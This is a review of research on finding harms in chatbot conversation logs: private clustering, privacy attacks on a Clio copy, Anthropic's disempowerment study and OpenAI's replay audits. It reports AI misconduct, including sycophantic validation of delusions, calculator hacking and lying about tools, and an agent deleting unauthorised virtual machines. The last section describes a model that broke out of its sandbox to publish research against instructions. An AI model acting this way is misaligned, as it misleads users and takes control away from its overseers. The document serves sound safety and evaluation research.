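Urania summarises and embeds conversations much as Clio does. It then uses a differentially private version of k-means to calculate noisy cluster centres and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, but never publishes the assignments. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.

Next, Urania samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model assigns each conversation up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. A model then describes the cluster from these keywords alone, without seeing any conversations. If an empty cluster passes the size threshold by chance, Urania gives it random keywords, so its description doesn't correspond to any conversations.

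The noise distorts results most in small clusters. If a cluster has ten conversations that all receive the same keyword, that keyword's true count is 10. In the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, each unused keyword has about a 7% chance of getting a noisy count of 10 or more, so about 15 irrelevant keywords from a list of 200 would reach that count. In a cluster of 150 conversations, the noise would hardly matter.

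The fixed keyword list is a more basic obstacle to finding new harms. It works rather like a small top-down taxonomy, since a word that isn't on it can't appear among a cluster's keywords. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. A tool without differential privacy put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues also tested lists built partly or wholly from the private conversations. These lists can pick up new words, but only words that enough of the conversations share.

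### What the guarantee cost

Anthropic had not released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues wrote a simplified version, Simple-Clio, to compare with Urania. They ran both tools on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of Simple-Clio's topics Urania also found. Urania found 72% of them with the loosest privacy setting and 8% with the strictest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

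Even the strictest setting was not very strict. The privacy allowances for its separate steps, including the keyword list, add up to an ε of 5, so the presence of one conversation could still make a result up to 148 times as likely.

Topic coverage also fell faster than the number of clusters. Between the loosest privacy setting and the next, Urania lost 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes some types of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Given how the noise works, the excluded types seem likely to be the unusual ones, which would be especially damaging for anyone looking for new harms.

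A language model compared the two tools' descriptions and chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. This is weak evidence that little was lost, because Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have chosen broad descriptions for seeming comprehensive, and that people might notice the missing detail. When a model scored the descriptions separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both tools averaged below 1.4.

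The test of Urania's privacy benefit was small. The researchers hid one sensitive conversation among 99 others in half of 200 runs and tried to tell from the published descriptions whether it was there. On a measure where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection, they scored 0.58 against Simple-Clio and 0.53 against Urania. The proof of Urania's privacy protection is a stronger argument for it than this difference. But the proof covers single conversations, so someone who has had 50 conversations about the same illness gets weaker protection.

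### What leaks from cluster descriptions

Two studies from 2026 tested how much private information can leak when a tool offers no such guarantee. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted marker strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. A simple tool clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Markers appeared in the published descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them (96.2%).

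That rate is weak evidence about Clio, which writes general descriptions and doesn't quote users. Mehta describes leakage as the expected outcome when summaries copy text. The defence is more relevant here. It published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or marker, which reduced the measured leaks to zero. The deletion rules included the markers' own patterns, so they might work less well on private details in ordinary prose.

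The defence also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters held only about 7% of the planted markers, which suggests they held a similarly small share of the conversations. Their loss would barely affect a measurement of a chatbot's most common uses, but it would remove two-fifths of the clusters available to someone searching for rare ones.

### Attacks on a copy of Clio

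A determined attacker is a harder test of privacy protection than accidental leakage. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and tried to make it reveal a user's illness. They mixed synthetic medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. Their attacker knew the user's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data and read the published cluster descriptions.

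The results depended on which models ran the copy. In the worst case, the attacker named an illness for 65% of the targets and was right for 98% of those it named. With Claude models, the attacker named one for 17% of the targets and was always right. A version of the attack that guessed for every target was right for 39% of them with Claude models, compared with 22% for guessing from age, gender and symptom alone.

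Larger datasets gave much better protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of users whose illness leaked fell from 26% in a dataset of 1,000 conversations to 2% in one of 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few certain leaks are a serious breach. That is fair for a tool that handles medical conversations, though their tests used invented patients and were not run on the live system.

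The most damaging result for Clio is the failure of its auditor, the last layer of privacy protection. Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted an illness, and it flagged none as a privacy violation. It gave more than half of them the top score, often on the grounds that they contained no names or places. Its 98% accuracy in the earlier test therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary details that together identify someone.

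Urania resisted the attack better. With Claude models, the attacker's answers were right 48% of the time at an ε of 25, because the noise sometimes put the wrong illness in the description. At an ε of 50, accuracy rose to 65%, and with another family of models it reached 100%, so a guarantee this loose may give no protection. Kairouz helped to develop Urania, but he and his co-authors are open about how much usefulness it loses.

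### Anthropic's reply

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described defences it was exploring, including better filtering and restricted access. In August 2026, Anthropic explained why it considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. Attackers would not know a study's question or dates in advance. Their conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic and then get past automated and human review.

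Anthropic also gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to attack the clusters from the three outside studies. They could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out an important kind of attacker, a researcher or a researcher's acquaintance who knows the design of a study and plants conversations for it. The audit doesn't rule out this attack, but Anthropic's argument about sampling is plausible, and Annamalai and colleagues' own results show that the attack weakens as the data grows. The practical risk seems low now, but it depends on how much effort attackers are willing to make.

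Anthropic's main response to the audit is to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies. In a study of 250,000 conversations, roughly the size of each of the three outside studies, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times. If the minimum rose from 10 users to 50, the chance that this harm would reach it would fall from more than 99.9% to less than 0.001%, even if every case came from a different user and k-means grouped the cases perfectly.

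## Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) screened about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They based the screen on a theory of how an AI assistant can undermine a person's autonomy, then clustered the flagged conversations to find out what was happening in them.

### The definition

In this theory, a person in a given situation is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves the user in any of these directions.

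Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature when they don't really hold that view, which distorts a value judgement. Or they might ask the assistant to write a public comment because they are short of time, then submit it even though it misstates their position, which distorts an action.

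The definition leaves out some things that people worry about. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS device doesn't count. Deferring to somebody else isn't disempowering in itself either.

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person's values are, so they mainly measured disempowerment *potential*. A doctor, for example, has the potential to disempower a patient even while behaving perfectly, because the doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what the patient understands about an illness. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only if the conversation contained a further sign of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude wrote.

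They also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it for daily life, and being vulnerable, for instance during a mental health crisis.

The researchers based even these top-level categories partly on real conversations, although they had already chosen empowerment as the subject. They first had a model write summaries, focused on empowerment and power dynamics, of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They then clustered the summaries and used the results alongside their own reasoning to develop the framework.

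### Screening, rating and clustering

The main sample was 1,499,397 randomly selected conversations from the consumer version of Claude, dated 12 to 19 December 2025. A hypothetical conversation can illustrate the procedure. A user asks whether a colleague's friendly texts mean that she loves him, and Claude replies that she definitely does.

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screens the conversation. It excludes purely technical work, plain factual questions and attempts at misuse, and keeps anything doubtful. It keeps this one because Claude has made a confident claim about another person's feelings.
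2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rates the conversation from "none" to "severe" on the three forms of disempowerment potential and the four amplifying factors. If any form reaches "moderate", it also looks for signs of actual disempowerment.
3. Opus writes a description of the relevant behaviour, covering both Claude and the user.
4. K-means clusters these descriptions, as in Clio, and a model summarises each cluster. The imaginary conversation would probably join a real cluster called "Romantic Interest Validation of Ambiguous Social Signals".

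The screen kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

Step 3 probably matters most for discovery. Clio's standard summary covers only what the user asked for, so it would group this conversation with ordinary dating advice, whereas the new description includes what Claude did wrong. Because "none" is an available rating, the study largely avoids asking a question that assumes Claude did something wrong.

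There is rather little evidence that the ratings are accurate. One person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, and Opus's ratings matched these 350 human ratings exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would pass it for every human rating except "severe".

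Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often Opus flags a conversation wrongly. It found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140 conversations. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations that passed the screen, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as it found. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates. They also noticed during development that cluster summaries did not always match the transcripts.

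### How common it was

The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of the study. Every figure is a share of the whole sample, not of the screened conversations.

| Form | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
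| Distorted actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe disempowerment potential was rare in all three forms, at fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about 1 in 300. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500 and severe deference to Claude's authority in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential mostly rose with the severity of each factor, which supports the researchers' guess that these factors are warning signs. But the same model rated both the potential and the factors from the same transcript, so some of the association may come from how it rates conversations.

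Disempowerment potential varied widely by subject. It was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about healthcare or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which appeared in roughly 40% of conversations.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, even at Claude's low rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Applying Claude's rate to other chatbots is a big assumption, since they behave differently and attract different users.

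The researchers say their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. This is plausible, but it depends on the detectors raising few false alarms, and the researchers had only a handful of real examples to check them against. They found no distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none happen, because the detector counted one only if a user adopted a moral view from Claude, later disowned it and blamed Claude, all in the same conversation.

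### What the clusters contained

The most alarming clusters involved delusions. In one, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and presented technical glitches or coincidences as proof. Claude replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the stories grew over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. In others, Claude agreed that users were prophets or had made revolutionary discoveries in physics.

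Across the 132 clusters of distorted beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Claude seldom invented facts. The second most common mechanism was false precision about things nobody could know, and the most common subject was what another person was thinking. In most of these conversations, the distortion escalated as users built on each confirmation.

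The value judgements were usually about someone who wasn't in the conversation. Users described a partner, parent or colleague and asked "am I wrong?", and Claude called that person "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Some users planned separations based on these judgements. In one cluster, Claude justified users' affairs while disparaging their spouses.

The typical distorted action was sending a message that Claude had written in full. Some users asked for wording before nearly every text to a romantic interest, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. In a cluster of about 50 cases of actual disempowerment, users sent messages that Claude had written or coached, and many regretted it, with reactions such as "It wasn't me."

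Users generally sought these replies and accepted them with little resistance. A test in which Claude manipulates a reluctant person would therefore miss most of the behavior in the clusters.

### Approval and the rise over time

To check whether users disliked potentially disempowering conversations, the researchers applied the same ratings to 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

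Timing may explain part of that gap. The share of thumbs up across all conversations rose from 76% in the first month to 84% in the last, and disempowerment potential also became more common over the period. Conversations with that potential therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. The researchers checked that the pattern held across subjects, but they describe no similar check by month. Still, nothing in the data suggests that users disliked these conversations, so a company that searched only its negative ratings would probably miss most of them.

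Approval was below average when users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. This is nearly true by definition, since the researchers counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret or something similar. Users who had adopted false beliefs remained unusually satisfied, but the definition partly explains this too, because one sign of a distorted belief was a user thanking Claude for opening their eyes.

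Interviews may miss the same harms. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, who consistently linked long-term use to gains in their own agency. They may well be right, since severe disempowerment is rare, but a person whom Claude had convinced of a conspiracy theory would also report feeling better informed.

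Developers also use ratings in training, through preference models that predict which replies people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 synthetic prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. This is less worrying than the thumbs-up data, but it also means that training with such a model won't remove the problem.

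Some examples from this test show how hard the category is to apply. In one, an imaginary user is tired, hasn't eaten by 1pm and begs the assistant to "just decide for me". A reply that tells the user to stop and eat counts as disempowering, though it is hard to see what harm it does. The approved reply also tells the user to eat, but adds that they know their own situation best.

The feedback data also show disempowerment potential increasing, most sharply from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim a cause. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out around that time, but the rise took months, which doesn't suggest a sudden effect. Personal subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects. The people who give feedback may have changed, users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles, or better models may have left fewer ordinary failures to complain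 about. The data aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, and the increase may not have occurred in conversations that nobody rated.

### What was new

None of the three forms of disempowerment looks new compared with Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy, which already has subdomains for false or misleading information, overreliance, and loss of human agency and autonomy. These subdomains cover most of the framework, although distorted value judgements fit them less neatly than the other two forms do.

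The lower-level patterns have a better claim to being discoveries, because the clustering procedure found scripted courtship and verdicts on absent spouses without anyone specifying them in advance. These patterns are mostly finer divisions of known harms, but they can be useful even if they surprise no one. A developer can quickly turn "calls a user's partner a narcissist after hearing one side" into a test case, whereas "loss of autonomy" gives little idea of what to test.

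Anthropic soon took a similar approach. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a new sample of 1 million conversations and found sycophancy in 25% of those about relationship guidance. Researchers identified how users pushed back before Claude gave in, for example by criticising its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic training scenarios from these patterns. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship guidance. Other parts of its training had also changed, so Anthropic doesn't credit the new data with the whole improvement.

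The study's most surprising finding was that the category for deference to Claude's authority also caught users who did the reverse, making Claude call them "Master" and act as a servant. This was the second most common role in those clusters. Sharma and colleagues treat it as a classifier error, but suggest that it might inflate some users' sense of their own authority. Clustering revealed this pattern, which the framework did not anticipate.

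### What the screen can miss

In a test on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, the screen discarded about 12% of those that the full ratings would have placed at moderate or severe on any of the seven scales. That is a good result for a filter that uses so little compute. But the test counted only losses from the framework's own categories, so it would not show whether the screen was discarding examples of other harms.

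The definition leaves out some harms. Incorrect code doesn't count as a distorted belief, so the study probably excludes a programmer who releases insecure software because Claude said it was safe. The framework also counts only harm to the user. If a woman leaves her husband because of Claude's verdict, the framework counts harm only if she comes to regret it, and then only the harm to her. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it would miss a dependence that grew over months of short, harmless-looking chats.

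Analysts using a framework can also find a harm but misclassify it. In one cluster of distorted actions, users made about 50 requests for complete news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, that would get past AI detectors. Sharma and colleagues include the cluster because the users contributed almost nothing to the writing. But the articles are more likely to harm readers than the users, and an analyst interested in disinformation would have put the cluster in a different category.

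Despite these gaps, clustering without a screen would probably not have done better. Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs were scattered across unrelated subjects, such as vaccines, physics, religion and romance. Screening raised their share from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 100, and the severity ratings then separated them from the rest. Screening also meant that the researchers didn't have to run an expensive model on the 93% of the sample it filtered out.

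A screen based on the right theory can catch harms that other safeguards miss, such as the earlier example of a chatbot that talks a lonely adult into dropping their friends. This study's screen would send that conversation for review if the user said they preferred Claude to other people.

The best check on a theory-led screen may be to start with people who already know they were harmed. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 such users, many of them from a support group. They developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, mainly from reading the logs but also from clinical descriptions of delusions. One code, for chatbots that present themselves as sentient, applied to 21% of the chatbots' messages. Sharma and colleagues have no separate category for this, although it appears in their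 clusters on attachment. Moore and colleagues also found that when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Sharma and colleagues' screen might discard some of those conversations as misuse.

The 19 people came forward themselves, and the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the sample can't show how common these behaviours are. But a developer could use the 28 codes as a second screen on random conversations, which would give a rate for each behaviour among people who never reported harm. The logs can also be used directly as tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals to test newer chatbots, which still show the behaviours typical of such spirals.

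## OpenAI's search for unknown failures in real use

OpenAI has looked for failures without starting from a theory like the one behind the disempowerment study. It searches for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It also gives old conversations to a model it hasn't released yet, then searches the model's replies for bad behaviour that nobody has listed.

OpenAI is looking for what it calls "misalignment", which in these studies roughly means that a model does something its developer or user wouldn't want. Some misalignment hurts people, but misalignment that is only a fault in the model and might hurt somebody later doesn't automatically belong in a harm taxonomy.

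### Reading users' reactions

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, starts from the idea that people react when a chatbot fails them, sometimes without realising it. The search has four steps:

1. Reasoning models, which Sheahan calls AI judges, read past ChatGPT conversations and pick out those in which the user's mood deteriorates. They read only conversations from users whose settings allow it.
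2. A judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change. It has no list of faults to choose from.
3. The judge describes the fault, quotes evidence for it and explains the apparent effect on the user.
4. Models cluster these descriptions and summarise the patterns.

The judges reviewed millions of conversations in several languages. Sheahan doesn't give the exact sample size or name the clustering algorithm, and publishes seven examples rather than a list of clusters.

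In one example, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, which could have meant a few cells or the whole row. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and, surprised and annoyed, reported that it had deleted all their data. The judge concluded that ChatGPT should have asked or chosen the less destructive option.

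Clio's standard summary covers only what the user asked for, so it would probably have grouped this conversation with other requests for spreadsheet help. Users' reactions also show what happened after someone followed the advice, which is usually missing from chat logs.

Sheahan doesn't separate harms from faults. The last column of the table does so, using the descriptions in the post.

| What ChatGPT did | How the user reacted | Harm or fault? |
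|---|---|---|
| Wrote a macro that deleted whole rows | Reported losing their data | Harm to the user |
| Coached a user in making a girl cry | Became anxious about her reply | Harm to the user, and possibly to the girl |
| Promised background work it couldn't do | Waited for hours, then complained | Minor harm to the user |
| Described the wrong earthquake and insisted it was right | Questioned the answer repeatedly | Fault that could endanger someone |
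| Polished a plea for a gift card | Sounded distressed in the plea itself | Possible harm to the recipient, if it was a scam |
| Guaranteed that its prompts would get past a content filter | Became frustrated when they failed | Fault that wasted time |
| Ended eight replies in a row with the same question | Told it to stop | Fault that annoyed the user |

None of the seven failures was clearly outside OpenAI's existing rules. Sheahan judges that five broke the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and that the repeated question was borderline. The gift-card message probably didn't break the Model Spec, but Sheahan treats it as help with a breach of OpenAI's Usage Policy. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document released with GPT-5.2, had already listed the false promise of background work as a form of deception a month earlier.

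### How well the judges did

To test the judges, Sheahan combined real conversations with examples from human red-teamers, covering both harmless and bad behaviour. Judges gave each fault they found a severity from 0 to 7, and Sheahan compared these scores with labels from human experts. GPT-5 agreed with the experts most, followed by the older o3 and then the still older o1, and the models ranked in the same order on F1.

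This is good evidence that newer models are better judges, but weaker evidence that they can find unknown faults, because the experts could label only faults they recognised. Sheahan reports that users seemed unable to perceive some of the faults, and this kind of test can check those only if the experts perceived them.

The clusters provided another check. Without being told what to expect, the judges found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. Users had already complained on social media that GPT-5 was less warm. Recovering known differences without a list of topics is a reasonable test of the method, and in that respect harder than Clio's main test, but it doesn't show that the method finds anything not already known.

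### What a bad mood doesn't reveal

Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to break the Model Spec, so searching them is only somewhat better than searching a random sample. If 5% of all conversations showed a worsening mood, they would contain only about a tenth of all violations, and the judges would never examine the rest.

The missing nine-tenths wouldn't be a random sample. Users object to what they notice and dislike, and Sharma and colleagues found that people gave potentially disempowering replies more approval than average. For example, a user who is told they are a prophet may leave the conversation pleased. Other users notice a failure but close the window without responding, so the log contains no reaction.

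People outside the conversation are even less likely to be noticed. The judges examined the gift-card message because the user described their own distress while asking someone for money, which the model interpreted as a sign that the user was upset. Sheahan calls it a fortunate catch. A scammer who made the same request in a cheerful tone would not have triggered the search.

A user's mood can also worsen for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as a bereavement. The judge can conclude that ChatGPT was not at fault, which should reduce the false alarms that Anthropic warned leading questions can cause. But it starts with a conversation that went badly and looks for something ChatGPT did to cause that, so it is probably somewhat biased towards finding fault.

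### Replaying old conversations

Researchers can search users' reactions only after a model is released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) look for failures before release by replaying old conversations using the new model (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

Suppose a user asked GPT-5 what a £340 bill would come to after a 15% discount. The researchers delete GPT-5's answer and everything after it, then have GPT-5.1 answer instead. They do this for a large random sample of conversations and run an automated audit of the new replies to look for unfamiliar misbehaviour. They add anything important to their list of categories, write a grading prompt for each category and estimate how often each will occur. If the company releases the model, they check the estimates by applying the same prompts to its real conversations.

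The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The researchers removed identifying information and excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

Their taxonomy had 20 categories. Eleven covered content or responses that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, help with violent crime and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. These nine are largely model faults, although a person who relies on an invented result can come to harm.

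Replay has two advantages over written tests. Models often recognise written tests and may then behave better than usual, but replayed conversations are harder to tell from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified about 99% or more of the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. Replay also lets researchers give two models exactly the same requests. If only the newer model misbehaves, that is good evidence that the behaviour arose with that model and not with a change in what people ask.

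### Calculator hacking

The researchers give one example of a new discovery, a habit of GPT-5.1 that they call calculator hacking. The model sometimes used its web search tool to do arithmetic, while behaving as if it had performed a search. In the discount example, it might enter the calculation into the browser, get £289 and present the result as something it had looked up.

Williams and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the training was meant to encourage. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes it as the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of the releases studied.

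Calculator hacking also coincided with a high overall rate of deception. In samples of traffic from trials before GPT-5.2's release, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 was deceptive 7.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 1.6%. The company counted reward hacking as a form of deception but didn't report how much of the difference was due to calculator hacking.

When researchers had GPT-5.1 respond to users' earlier conversations with GPT-5, the automated audit picked out calculator hacking. The original conversations only needed to contain ordinary questions that would prompt the new model to do it, not examples of the behavior. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that even WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 led GPT-5.1 to do it, at a rate similar to that in real use.

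In one respect, this is the most convincing discovery from chat logs so far, because replay ties the behaviour to a particular model. But Williams and colleagues ran this audit when OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking, so they say that it *would have* revealed the problem before release. They call the result limited evidence, based on one fairly common behaviour.

Calculator hacking is a model fault rather than a harm. A user with a discounted bill loses nothing if the arithmetic is right. But people trust an answer more when they think it comes from a source, so the same behavior could mislead someone about a medicine dose or a tax threshold. It looks like a subcategory of "lying about tools", which is also on the list of 20, but it deserves separate tracking because it probably has a specific cause in training that developers can look for.

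### How accurate the forecasts were

For disallowed content, Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a fixed set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't predict any change.

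Predicting exact rates was harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as the number of cases in every 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
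| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted almost exactly that increase. Replay missed a rise of more than half in the rate of emotional reliance. That category would cover a chatbot talking a lonely adult into dropping their friends, so testing by replay before release could miss such harms.

Across all 20 categories, the replay forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed, which makes that assumption hard to improve on. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay was closer than the assumption in 8. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but they can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

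OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. The researchers filed forecasts the day they registered the study, before the model came out. They then improved their method and filed new forecasts in April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. This is a fair way to test accuracy, but it isn't quite the same as forecasting before release.

The worst error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real product. They tested this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates but didn't. They suspect the problem was in the software they used to generate replies, which they say they have since fixed.

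An error of this size matters even more for discovery than for forecasting. In 200,000 replies, a behaviour would appear about 70 times at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, but only three or four times at a rate of 1.7. If calculator hacking had first arisen with GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.1, the audit would have had very few examples to find.

### What the audit can miss

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misbehaviour in more than 1 in 35,000 replies in real use. The threshold comes from the same arithmetic as the search for rare harms with Clio. They assumed that their audit would find every new type that occurred at least 10 times in the sample of 700,000 replies. A type that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than 10 times is about 0.5%. If there were up to ten such types, the chance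 of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

The audit found none. But this result depends on the assumption that the audit never overlooks a behaviour that occurs 10 times, and only one published case, calculator hacking, tests whether it can find something new. By the same standard, a replay of 200,000 conversations could be trusted only for behaviours that occur at least once in 10,000 replies.

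The researchers accept that rarer failures need other methods. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including even one case.

Even a larger replay would miss some harms. The new model writes only one reply, so the audit can't follow a relationship that develops over months. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their estimates when they simulated several turns, but those experiments were preliminary. Because the audit looks for misaligned behaviour by the model, it also would not identify a new type of harm in which a user takes good advice and uses it to hurt someone.

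Old conversations also reflect how people used an old model, so few will include requests for things only the new version can do. Sheahan and Carroll saw a related problem with WildChat, which consists mostly of short chats. Predictions based on it were fairly accurate for ordinary conversational failures, but the errors for six categories linked to agents were about 37 times as large as for the others.

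The graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. For example, they identify a fabricated fact by finding reasoning in which the model indicates that the statement is untrue. A model that reasons less openly would therefore be harder to audit. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

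An agent may take hundreds of actions with software tools before it finishes a task, and each result affects what it does next. Replaying such work on live systems would be dangerous, since the untested model might delete something. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services.

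OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its staff had used its coding agent, Codex. Another model saw a real session and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. When the simulation used all the extra information, the model chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method. Replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of the model's actual use inside OpenAI showed increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, and later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be gone.

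That could harm a person, but replay only estimated how often agents would overstep and did not discover the behaviour. OpenAI found no calculator hacking and no new class of misbehaviour when it replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also said it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because its method had changed too much. The GPT-5.4 study therefore remains the best test of whether replay predicts real behaviour.

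### A model that would not give up

In 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but after an hour this one found a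 weakness in the sandbox and published the result.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in record-breaking entries. It is hard to call this a harm to the contestants, but OpenAI lost control of its own unpublished research. The same behaviour with customers' data would be far more serious.

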